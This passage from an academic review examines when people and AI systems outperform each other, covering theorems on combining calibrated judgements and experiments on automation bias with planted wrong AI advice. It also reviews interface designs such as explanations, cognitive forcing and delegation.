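| 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At each clinic, the person gives ten cases a 0.9 probability of being positive, and nine of them are. The person gives another five cases a probability of 0.4, and two of them are positive. The person is therefore calibrated, and so is the AI. If the person and the AI each answer "yes" above 0.5 and "no" below it, each alone gets 12 of the 15 cases right.

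The person and the AI disagree on two cases. At clinic A, following the more confident party means answering "yes" to both, which is wrong both times, so the pair gets 11 right. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.65 and leads to the same two mistakes. Answering "no" whenever they disagree would get 13 right. At clinic B, following the more confident party gets 13 right and answering "no" gets 11. The pair cannot tell from the probabilities which clinic they are in.

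Calibration doesn't help because it describes an average over all the cases where someone says 0.9. At clinic A, when the person says 0.9, they are right all nine times the AI agrees and wrong the one time it doesn't.

The proof builds a bad situation for any rule that sometimes sides with each party. With a person and an AI, it goes like this:

1. Find a pair of probabilities on which the rule goes against the person. There must be one, or the rule would always follow the person.
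2. Invent a kind of case that produces this pair of probabilities, and make the rule's answer to it wrong. Let each party confuse this case with one other kind of case that has the opposite answer, and let them know the answer to everything else. By choosing how common each kind is, one can make both parties calibrated.
3. The rule gets the invented case wrong. The person gets it right, and errs only on the rarer case that they confuse with it, so the person beats the rule. The AI does at least as well as the rule too.
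4. Do the same for a pair of probabilities on which the rule goes against the AI, then mix the two situations in equal parts. The rule now does worse than both parties.

This is a worst-case result and gives no estimate of how often such situations arise. It covers only yes-or-no questions, rules without any randomness, and scoring by the number of correct answers. With squared error as the score, averaging the two probabilities could never do worse than the worse party. The theorem covers rules that use both parties' probabilities on every case, so it is stronger than Campagner and colleagues' description, which limits it to rules that use only each party's overall accuracy.

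The theorem allows one kind of teamwork, in which one party makes all the decisions and the other overrules them only when certain. A calibrated party who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is never wrong, even when the other party disagrees. A probability of 0.95 isn't enough, because it could be wrong in exactly the cases where the other party disagrees. One version of this is what the psychologist Paul Meehl called the "broken leg" case. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can safely overrule it. People who say they are certain are sometimes wrong, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

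### Learning who is right in a disagreement

Someone who kept records at clinic A would eventually notice that "no" is the right answer whenever the person and the AI disagree. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the records show how often each combination of the two answers and the truth occurs, which neither party's calibration reveals. Peng and colleagues point out that independent mistakes would also allow a guarantee, as they do when a large jury votes, but nobody can assume that a person and an AI make mistakes independently.

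Joint records take time to build. The pair disagrees on 2 cases in 15, so they would need 150 cases with known outcomes to see 20 disagreements. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) also uses cases with known outcomes, to estimate how strongly a person's judgements correlate with a language model's before combining them.

In *learning to defer*, engineers train a system on joint records to decide whether the AI should answer a case or pass it to a person. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies a similar idea to organisations. Experts evaluate some of the AI's answers. The organisation then uses their evaluations to decide which answers to release and which to send to people, while keeping the error rate among the released answers under a set limit. This is a statistical form of informed delegation.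 The paper also proves a lower bound on the expert effort any such procedure needs.

Sometimes the person decides when to hand control to the AI. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) considers AI systems that act without review, such as a semi-autonomous car whose driver chooses when to let it drive. The AI's value then depends on whether people hand over control in the right situations, so engineers have to judge it by how well the driver and the car do together.

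Joint records also go out of date when a company updates its model. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a perfectly rational person could do without knowing how good the AI is, beyond some minimum link between its predictions and the truth. If the AI's errors tend to go the opposite way from the person's, there is a way to use its predictions that is sure to improve on the person's own. If their errors tend to go the same way, the guarantee survives only if

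largest possible error covariance < smallest possible covariance of the AI with the truth × share of the person's signal that is noise.

If 20% of a person's signal is noise, the guarantee holds only if the errors overlap at most a fifth as much as the AI's signal overlaps with the truth. A better forecaster has less noise, so the limit on shared error is even tighter. On real forecasting and social-science questions, Byun and Wilder found that people's errors and language models' errors tended to go the same way. Telling the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced this overlap but didn't reliably remove it. Byun and Wilder compare the pair only with the person alone, so the guarantee is only of augmentation. Without the guarantee, people may still gain from an AI, but they can't be sure of it in advance.

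### When the AI repeats what the person already knows

So far the problem has been a lack of information about who is right. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, add a mistake in how people use what they have. They split the effect of an AI's advice into two parts:

improvement from the AI = marginal value − behavioural penalty.

The *marginal value* is how much an ideal user would gain by adding the AI's information to their own. The *behavioural penalty* is how much a real user loses by combining the two badly. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the person does worse with the AI than alone.

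They give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy. A patient flagged by one of them has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the chance is 83%, so an AI that is nearly useless alone can be very valuable to a doctor. But if the AI flagged the patient only because it had read the same test result as the doctor, its flag would add nothing and the chance would still be 6.5%. A doctor who believed it was 83% would be committing *correlation neglect*, treating two opinions as independent when they rest on shared evidence. Researchers have seen radiologists do this with real AI predictions.

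To study this in general, Amin and colleagues imagine that the world contains many small clues to some quantity. The person and the AI each hold some of the clues and average them. The *information overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Let τ₀, τ_H and τ_A be the amounts of information in common background knowledge, the person's clues and the AI's clues, and let T be their total. The expected squared errors are then:

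- person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- person with AI, neglecting correlation: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The last term is the cost of overlap, which vanishes if the AI's clues are all new to the person. When background knowledge is worth as much as the person's clues, the formulas give these results:

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
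| Low (45%) | Never | Until the AI has 1.55 times the person's information | Above 1.55 times |
| Intermediate (67%) | Until the AI has 0.68 times the person's information | From 0.68 to 1.10 times | Above 1.10 times |
| High (85%) | Until the AI has as much information as the person | Never | Once it has more |

Below 50% overlap, even a weak AI helps, because most of what it contributes is new. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI does harm, because the person counts the shared clues twice and gets little new information. A stronger AI adds enough new information to outweigh the double counting, but the benefit is small. At 67% overlap, when the AI and the person have equal information, each has an expected error of 0.50 alone and the pair has 0.48. Above 75% overlap in this setting, the person should work alone or leave the task to the AI, whichever is more accurate.

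### Does better AI make automation inevitable?

In every row of the table, AI alone performs best once it is good enough. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. Their argument is worth taking seriously because it doesn't require the person to be lazy or ignorant, but it does depend on some strong assumptions.

The first is that overlap stays the same as the AI improves. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming the AI draws new clues at random from a fixed pool. But overlap is a share of the *AI's* clues, so if it stays fixed, an AI with more clues also has more of the person's. At 25% overlap, an AI with 20 clues has 5 of the person's, and one with 40 clues has 10. If the person has only 10 clues, the second AI has all of them and does better without the person.

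Rearranging the formulas shows that AI alone beats the person with AI only when it has more than half of the person's clues. (The exact threshold is a share of 1/2 + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_A)).) Suppose a doctor has ten clues, seven of which come from examining the patient and never reach the AI. The AI can then have at most three of the doctor's clues, so it will never do better alone than the doctor does with it, however many other clues it collects. Automation is inevitable only where AI can access more than half of what the person knows. Such access seems likely for an analyst who works entirely from documents that the AI can also read, and much less likely for a nurse at a bedside, at least until cameras and recorded conversations give the AI the same clues.

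Even so, the person's contribution can be tiny. If the AI had 100 clues, including three of the doctor's ten, its expected error would be 0.091 alone and 0.088 with the doctor. A hospital might reasonably decide that a 4% improvement isn't worth the doctor's time. The model measures only accuracy, so keeping a person on the task can count as better even when almost any employer would take them off it.

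The second assumption is that people never learn. An ideal user in the model never does worse than the AI alone, so automation outperforms collaboration only because people keep counting shared evidence twice. Training might reduce that mistake, as might an interface that separates what is new in the AI's advice from what the person already knows. Amin and colleagues also suggest training AI to predict what people miss. But their model also assumes that people know exactly how accurate they and the AI are. Someone who overrated their own judgement could do worse than the model predicts, and automation would then outperform collaboration sooner.

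*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) asks why a person should be involved at all, ethical and legal reasons aside, if they could do better by always following the AI. When the AI has nearly all the information the person has, and the person can't tell when the AI is wrong, there is no good reason to involve them for the sake of accuracy.

### Answers that neither party proposed

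Most of these results are about combining two finished answers. Donahue and colleagues assume that the pair's error on each kind of case lies somewhere between the person's and the AI's, which rules out a new answer better than both. Peng and colleagues let the person and the AI exchange one probability each. In the model of Amin and colleagues, the doctor can't ask the AI which test results it used, although the answer might be enough to prevent double-counting of evidence. So an impossibility result for these settings doesn't show that a conversation between the person and the AI would fail.

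How well a pair can do depends on whether it chooses between two answers or combines them into a new one. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) compares a pair with a perfect referee who picks the better of the two answers on every case. Maya's referee would score 92, and she could never beat that by choosing between her answer and the AI's. With numerical estimates, she could beat the referee by averaging. If she guessed 80, the AI guessed 120 and the truth was 100, the average would be exactly right, while either guess would be off by 20. Ferrario proves that blending can't beat the referee on yes-or-no questions under the usual ways of scoring probabilities, as long as the blended probability stays between the original two. Maya's 3 points are consistent with this result because achieving synergy is much easier than beating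 the referee.

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) says it is still unclear how to guarantee synergy in average accuracy. It instead has a person propose a set of possible answers, such as several diagnoses, which the AI helps revise. The goal is to add correct answers the person missed without removing correct ones they already had.

Work like *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) comes closest to a theory of dialogue. In it, two parties take turns stating predictions until they roughly agree. Each party's predictions must be right on average, even given what the other has just said. Neither party at clinic A meets this standard, since the person's 0.9 means something different when the AI predicts 0.4. If both parties meet it, every round in which they still disagree makes the predictions more accurate. For example, when they differ by at least 0.1 on every case, a round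 lowers the average squared error by about 0.01. Large disagreements can't last, because the error can't fall below zero.

Even here, the parties exchange only predictions about something that has a right answer. A lawyer and a chatbot who draft a contract together may produce a clause that neither would have written alone, and we can't use these theorems to judge whether that clause is good.

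## Experiments that give people wrong AI advice

A person can improve on an AI only by catching some of its mistakes, and average accuracy may not show whether anyone does. Suppose an AI gets 98 of 100 files right. A reviewer who catches both errors scores 100, while one who accepts every answer without opening a file scores 98, and few studies are large enough to detect that difference. Researchers therefore decide in advance which pieces of advice will be wrong, include many of them, and count how often people follow them.

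### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the answer is five. Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance. The data cover 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at a puzzle.

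In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer on the rest. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, which Shaw and Nave round to a gain of 25 points and a loss of 15. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those working alone (77% against 65%), and those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

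People accepted 79.8% of the chatbot's wrong answers in the first experiment and 73.2% across all the experiments pooled, which is why reports of this work give both 80% and 73%. Both figures count only the trials in which the chatbot was wrong and the person had consulted it. In the first experiment, people consulted it on about 53% of the puzzles it got wrong, so they accepted its wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles.

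Even the 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because the planted error was the answer that people tend to give anyway. If the people who consulted it would have got 46% right alone, as the unaided group did, then wrong advice cut their accuracy to at most 20% and turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly a quarter of those trials. Shaw and Nave can't tell which trials these were, because they didn't ask people for their own answers first.

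They define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, but they measure it by whether people followed a wrong answer, so someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing still counts as having surrendered. People may also follow a wrong answer because they can't solve the puzzle. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) cites several studies which argue that scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test largely reflect numerical or other cognitive ability. People who can't do the algebra will struggle to check the answer however hard they try. The experiments are good evidence that people miss an AI's errors, but weaker evidence that they do so because they don't think.

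### Time pressure, rewards and personal differences

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the limit, people who used the chatbot often got 71.3% right when it was right, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. In the pooled results, the limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both when people worked alone and when they had an accurate chatbot. This suggests that an accurate chatbot raised scores without reducing the effect of time pressure, which differs slightly from Shaw and Nave's conclusion that accurate AI buffers that effect.

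In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20%, and they accepted slightly more of its right answers. So they were better at telling good advice from bad, which is more useful than just trusting the AI less.

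| Percentage correct | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Rewards and feedback also made people much better at the puzzles on their own. Wrong chatbot advice lowered their scores by about 19 points from that higher baseline, compared with a 12-point drop for people without rewards. The difference could easily be chance, because each person did only one puzzle alone, but there is no sign here that motivation removes the harm. Shaw and Nave also gave the rewards and feedback together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

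People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. With each extra standard deviation of trust, the odds of following a wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle were about 4.4 times as high. Those odds were about 63% lower with each extra standard deviation of fluid intelligence (reasoning ability on unfamiliar problems), and roughly half as high with the same increase in enjoyment of effortful thought. These are correlations, and participants rated their trust after using the chatbot, so their experience with it may have affected their ratings.

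### When consulting the chatbot pays

If the gain of 25 points and the loss of 15 stayed fixed, access to the chatbot would raise average accuracy whenever it was right with a probability *p* such that

25*p* > 15(1 − *p*), or *p* > 15/40 = 37.5%.

In the best-known demonstration of cognitive surrender, people with access to a chatbot did better on average than people working alone, scoring about 51% compared with 46%, because the chatbot was right about half the time.

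Participants also used some judgement, rejecting wrong advice more often than right advice. Someone who copied every answer would need the chatbot to be right 45.8% of the time to match the unaided group. The real break-even point is lower because participants were selective.

A chatbot that is right 40% of the time may still not be worth consulting, because the calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose an AI that helps with drug doses corrects many small slips but occasionally introduces a large overdose. If each mistake it introduces does ten times as much harm as each mistake it prevents, the AI has to be right 86% of the time to be worth using. If each does a hundred times as much harm, the AI has to be right more than 98% of the time.

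The break-even point also depends on the user. Someone who gets 90% right alone can gain at most 10 percentage points from good advice and can lose far more from bad advice. Participants chose when to consult the chatbot, and in the second experiment the frequent users trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thought less than the others did. The effects might therefore be quite different if an employer required everyone to use it.

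In the first experiment, people were also more overconfident with the chatbot. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 20 when they worked alone. Overconfidence matters because it makes people less likely to seek a second opinion.

Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice. Their participants couldn't know the chatbot was rigged, and it was reasonable to follow a product that usually gets such puzzles right. Their delegation was blind because they didn't know how often this chatbot was wrong, and many had no check that would have exposed an unreliable one.

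### Whether people notice that an AI is unreliable

The break-even calculation also assumes that people would keep treating a bad chatbot as they treat a good one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Students answered the questions alone and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer to a question they had been unsure about.

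When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, they adjusted to the assistant's record. In the final conversation of the first experiment, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 95% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 61% of the time. But 61% is high for an assistant that had been wrong all four times, even allowing for the 40% of students who might have switched by chance because they were so unsure. Without feedback, students didn't adjust at all. A consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, and a consistently right one 38%.

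This assistant was told to be as persuasive as possible, so it was a harder test than ordinary bad advice. The result about feedback is still worrying, because people often ask an AI about things they can't check, so they may never find out whether it was right.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how often people decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave had not done. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives, because the language model they used nearly always got these wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a later experiment, AI access raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 and cut correct answers from 28% to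 10%. Paying 10 cents for each right answer and charging 10 cents for each wrong one made people consult the AI a little less and raised their accuracy with it to 17%. When the advice appeared without people asking for it, they declined to answer just as rarely.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain this, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and someone who expects a chatbot to know about films has good reason to answer after asking it. The experiments do show that people who would otherwise say "I don't know" can end up giving an AI's wrong answer instead. This matters wherever admitting doubt would have sent the case to someone better informed.

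### Radiologists and doctors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. The radiologists were given suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
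|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of these cases right. They averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how accurate the radiologists were without suggestions.

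An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Yan Chen and colleagues had ten readers go through 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, working alone, the readers found 71% of the cancers the tool missed, but only 39% when they used it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on those images when the readers had the tool. False alarms did not lower accuracy in the same way, since readers correctly assessed 39% of the healthy women the tool had wrongly flagged, up from 21% when working alone. Readers can examine a wrong mark and reject it, but nothing prompts them to check an area the tool left unmarked.

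Doctors trained to be critical of AI can still be misled by its errors. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The scores average over all six cases, so if the harm fell only on the three with errors, the difference there was about 28 points.

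Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that training did not make these doctors immune, but the trial can't rule out that it helped, because every doctor had taken the course. The trial also had no group without AI, so we don't know whether doctors given the flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. In a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that a warning display raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points.

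Some of this may have little to do with AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. But chatbots may be unusually good at defending a position. When Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human advisers who had to make their own case, participants went along with the AI 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time.

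### When errors are rare

The AI was wrong in 30% of the main cases for Dratsch's radiologists and in half of them for Qazi's doctors. Sánchez observes that the AI's error rate in Dratsch's study, 12 wrong suggestions in 40, is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the radiologists' ratings had no consequences for patients. At a realistic error rate, wrong advice would do much less harm overall. If the inexperienced radiologists kept the accuracies in the table, they would get 62% of cases right with an AI that was wrong 30% of the time and 79% with one that was wrong 1% of the time.

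However, each error might be harder to catch when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools, as a stand-in for airport baggage screening. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same effect in radiologists by slipping known cancers into the ordinary work of a breast-screening service. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers there, but only 12% when they read the same images in a test set where half the cases were cancers.

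Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, partly because of fatigue and boredom in long watches and partly because it is rational. Suppose that wrongly overruling an AI's answer is as bad as approving an error. A reviewer who sees something odd in an answer should then overrule it only if the odd sign is more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely when the AI is wrong as when it is right, where *e* is the AI's error rate. This threshold is 2.3 at an error rate of 30% and 99 at an error rate of 1%. When errors are rare, a sensible reviewer will therefore let through many that they would have caught in an experiment. If a missed error is 50 times worse than a needless correction, the threshold at a 1% error rate falls to about 2, and the reviewer should be nearly as suspicious as the people in the experiments. Few reviewers can stay that suspicious when as many as 98 of every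 100 suspicions prove unfounded.

In cancer screening, few women have cancer, and the AI misses only a small share of those cancers. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer and the AI misses one cancer in ten, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year will see about three cancers that the AI missed. The radiologist will find it hard to stay alert for so few cases and can hardly learn from them.

Evidence from real work is less alarming than the experiments, though it measures something different. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial of nearly 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which include those that screening missed, were no more common with AI. So any cancers that radiologists overlooked because the AI didn't flag them did not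 outweigh the extra ones it helped them find. The trial can't show how many of the AI's misses a radiologist would have caught alone. Clinicians also accept wrong advice in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

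Planting errors at a realistic rate would answer the question better, but it requires many cases. A researcher needs about 100 errors to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the share that reviewers catch. That means about 330 cases if the AI is wrong 30% of the time and 10,000 if it is wrong 1% of the time. Few experiments can have participants review that many cases, but an organisation can reach the number over months by planting errors in its reviewers' everyday work.

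## Experiments that change how the person and the AI share the work

People who miss many of an AI's errors might catch more if they worked with it differently. Researchers have varied what the AI displays beside its answer, when people see the answer, who decides which cases the AI handles, and whether people can question the AI. Most of the best-known experiments used image classifiers or simulated advice, so their results may not carry over to chatbots.

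### Explanations and confidence scores

An AI that explains its answers might let people spot faulty reasoning. By 2020, several studies had found that people did better with an AI that explained its answers than alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the eight such studies they looked at, people with the AI never did better than the AI alone. In one, people correctly classified 51% of hotel reviews as genuine or fake by themselves and 75% with an AI, but the AI alone classified 87% correctly.

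Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 law-school admission questions. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the admission questions right. Some participants saw its answer with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer. On the reviews, a bonus for scoring above 90% gave people a reason not to copy the AI.

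People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score achieved synergy on all three tasks. On beer reviews they scored 89%, compared with 82% for people alone. Adding an explanation made no significant difference (88%), even when a human expert had chosen the highlights. On beer reviews and law questions, explanations tended to help when the AI was right and do harm when it was wrong. People may have treated an explanation as an argument for the answer instead of a way to test it. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were obvious to most people.

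Explanations may have had little to add to the confidence scores. The AI made only one mistake on the 25 reviews where it was most confident and seven on the other 25. Someone who copied the AI on the more confident half and judged the rest alone, with 82% accuracy, would also have scored 89%, assuming people found the rest no harder. Every participant who had the AI's help saw a confidence score, so the experiment can't show how much the scores helped.

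A confidence score helps only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In the earlier experiment on combining people's answers with an AI's, GPT-5-mini was not less confident when it was wrong, so its scores would have been of little use to users. High confidence can also make people try less hard, according to research cited in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025). *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations, but other evidence is negative, so it would be unwise to assume that an explanation makes people better at catching errors.

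### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to replace 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, sometimes with a confidence score. In the forcing designs, they had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

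| Correctly chose the ingredient to replace | No AI | Ordinary designs | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice but barely changed overall accuracy. The two rows imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, so people must also have rejected some good advice. At those rates, forcing raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. If the AI is wrong less often than that, forcing makes sense only where accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

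The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over having them wait. Adding a confidence score to the explanation also made no significant difference.

Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thought more than people who enjoy it less, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second, though the second rise could be chance. On the easier measure in the table, the two groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

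In ChatBench, a newer study with chatbots, Chang and colleagues randomly chose which people had to answer each question alone first. With GPT-4o, both groups scored about 78%, averaged over the 396 questions. With Meta's much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, people who answered alone first scored 73% and the others 69%. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it fits the idea that forming a view first helps most when the AI is often wrong.

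Some researchers call deliberate obstacles like waiting or answering first "productive friction", as in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026).

### Who decides which cases the AI takes

People can divide the cases with the AI instead of reviewing its every answer. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) ran two main studies with 902 people, who sorted photographs of everyday objects and animals into ten classes. In some conditions people could hand any image to an image-recognition program, and in another the program could hand images to them.

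People and the AI together outperformed the AI alone only when the AI delegated images to people. Even help from people who were poor at the task then improved the results. When people delegated to the AI, they chose badly, and they improved only slightly after the researchers taught them to keep the images they were sure of and hand over the rest. They followed the rule and seemed to like having the AI's help, but they lacked what Fügener and colleagues call *metaknowledge*, the ability to tell which images they would get right.

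Suppose a person gets 70 of 100 images right and an AI gets 80. If the person knows exactly which 70 they will get right, they can hand the other 30 to the AI. If the AI gets 18 of those right, the total is 88. But if the person has no idea which ones they will get right and keeps 70 at random, they will get about 49 of them right and the AI will get about 24 of the other 30. The total is then about 73, which is lower than the 80 the AI would have scored alone.

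*Enhancing AI Use* cites earlier research that found people often delegate too little and delegate the wrong tasks. Chatbots should not necessarily divide the work instead, because a program can delegate well only if its confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong, and GPT-5-mini's confidence did not.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied how people delegate questions to an AI in advance and how they decide whether to adopt its answers. It covered 24 question-answering games with 23 human players and 16 AI agents. The agents outperformed the human teams, but the study reports that people and AI did better together than separately. However, the questions exploited known weaknesses of AI, so people had more chances to help than they would in ordinary work.

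### Conversation and collaborative ability

Most of the people in these experiments couldn't ask the AI questions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed the ChatBench conversations to find out what people gain from working with a chatbot and why some gain more than others. They used 11,008 answers to the 396 questions from 667 people, who worked first alone and then with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B.

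People working alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly. Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o alone got 71% right and Llama-3.1-8B alone got 39%. After accounting for question difficulty and each person's ability, they estimate that working with GPT-4o raised accuracy by 24 percentage points on average and working with Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 16. The Llama-3.1-8B result is surprising because, by these figures, the model was less accurate than the people it helped.

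Their statistical model gives each person two abilities. *Solo ability*, θ, is how well they answer alone, and *collaborative ability*, κ, is how well they answer with the AI. Each question has a difficulty, β, which changes by γ when people have the AI. The chance of a right answer depends on the gap between ability and difficulty:

- alone: θ − β
- with AI: κ − (β + γ)

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of a correct answer, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Suppose two people each have a solo ability of 0, but their collaborative abilities are 1 and 2. On a question where β and γ are 0, each has a 50% chance alone, but with the AI the first has a 73% chance and the second 88%. The second person might ask clearer questions or judge the replies better. The model can separate weak performers from people who got hard questions, because different people answered the same questions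 with and without AI.

Two statistical models were compared. One gave each person a single ability, and the other gave each person separate abilities for working alone and with AI. The second was better at predicting answers that had not been used to fit the models. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, so the people who did best alone were often not the best with AI. But this estimate uses only three solo answers per person, which is very few for measuring solo ability. Among people who answered six questions alone, the estimated correlation was 0.64, so the true correlation may be higher than 0.34.

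People who were weaker when working alone gained the most from AI, which narrowed the spread in ability by about 59%. Part of this narrowing is a ceiling effect, since people who already get nearly everything right have little room to improve.

To find out what makes a good collaborator, Riedl and Weidmann had a language model rate people's messages for *theory of mind*, here meaning signs that the writer was thinking about what the chatbot knew and needed to be told. People with higher ratings did better with the AI but not reliably better alone. However, messages could also earn credit for greetings and requests for explanation, and the chatbot's replies depended on the same messages. People with high ratings may just have written better prompts, and Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that they can't establish the cause.

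### Questions the AI could not solve alone

A person can score better with a chatbot just by copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann's main evidence that people did more than copy is that they also improved on questions the AI could not solve alone. On their model's scale, the improvement was 0.80 on those questions and 1.40 on the rest. For someone with a 50% chance of answering correctly alone, that means a 69% chance on the questions the AI could not solve and 80% on the others. People who gained more on one kind of question also tended to gain more on the other.

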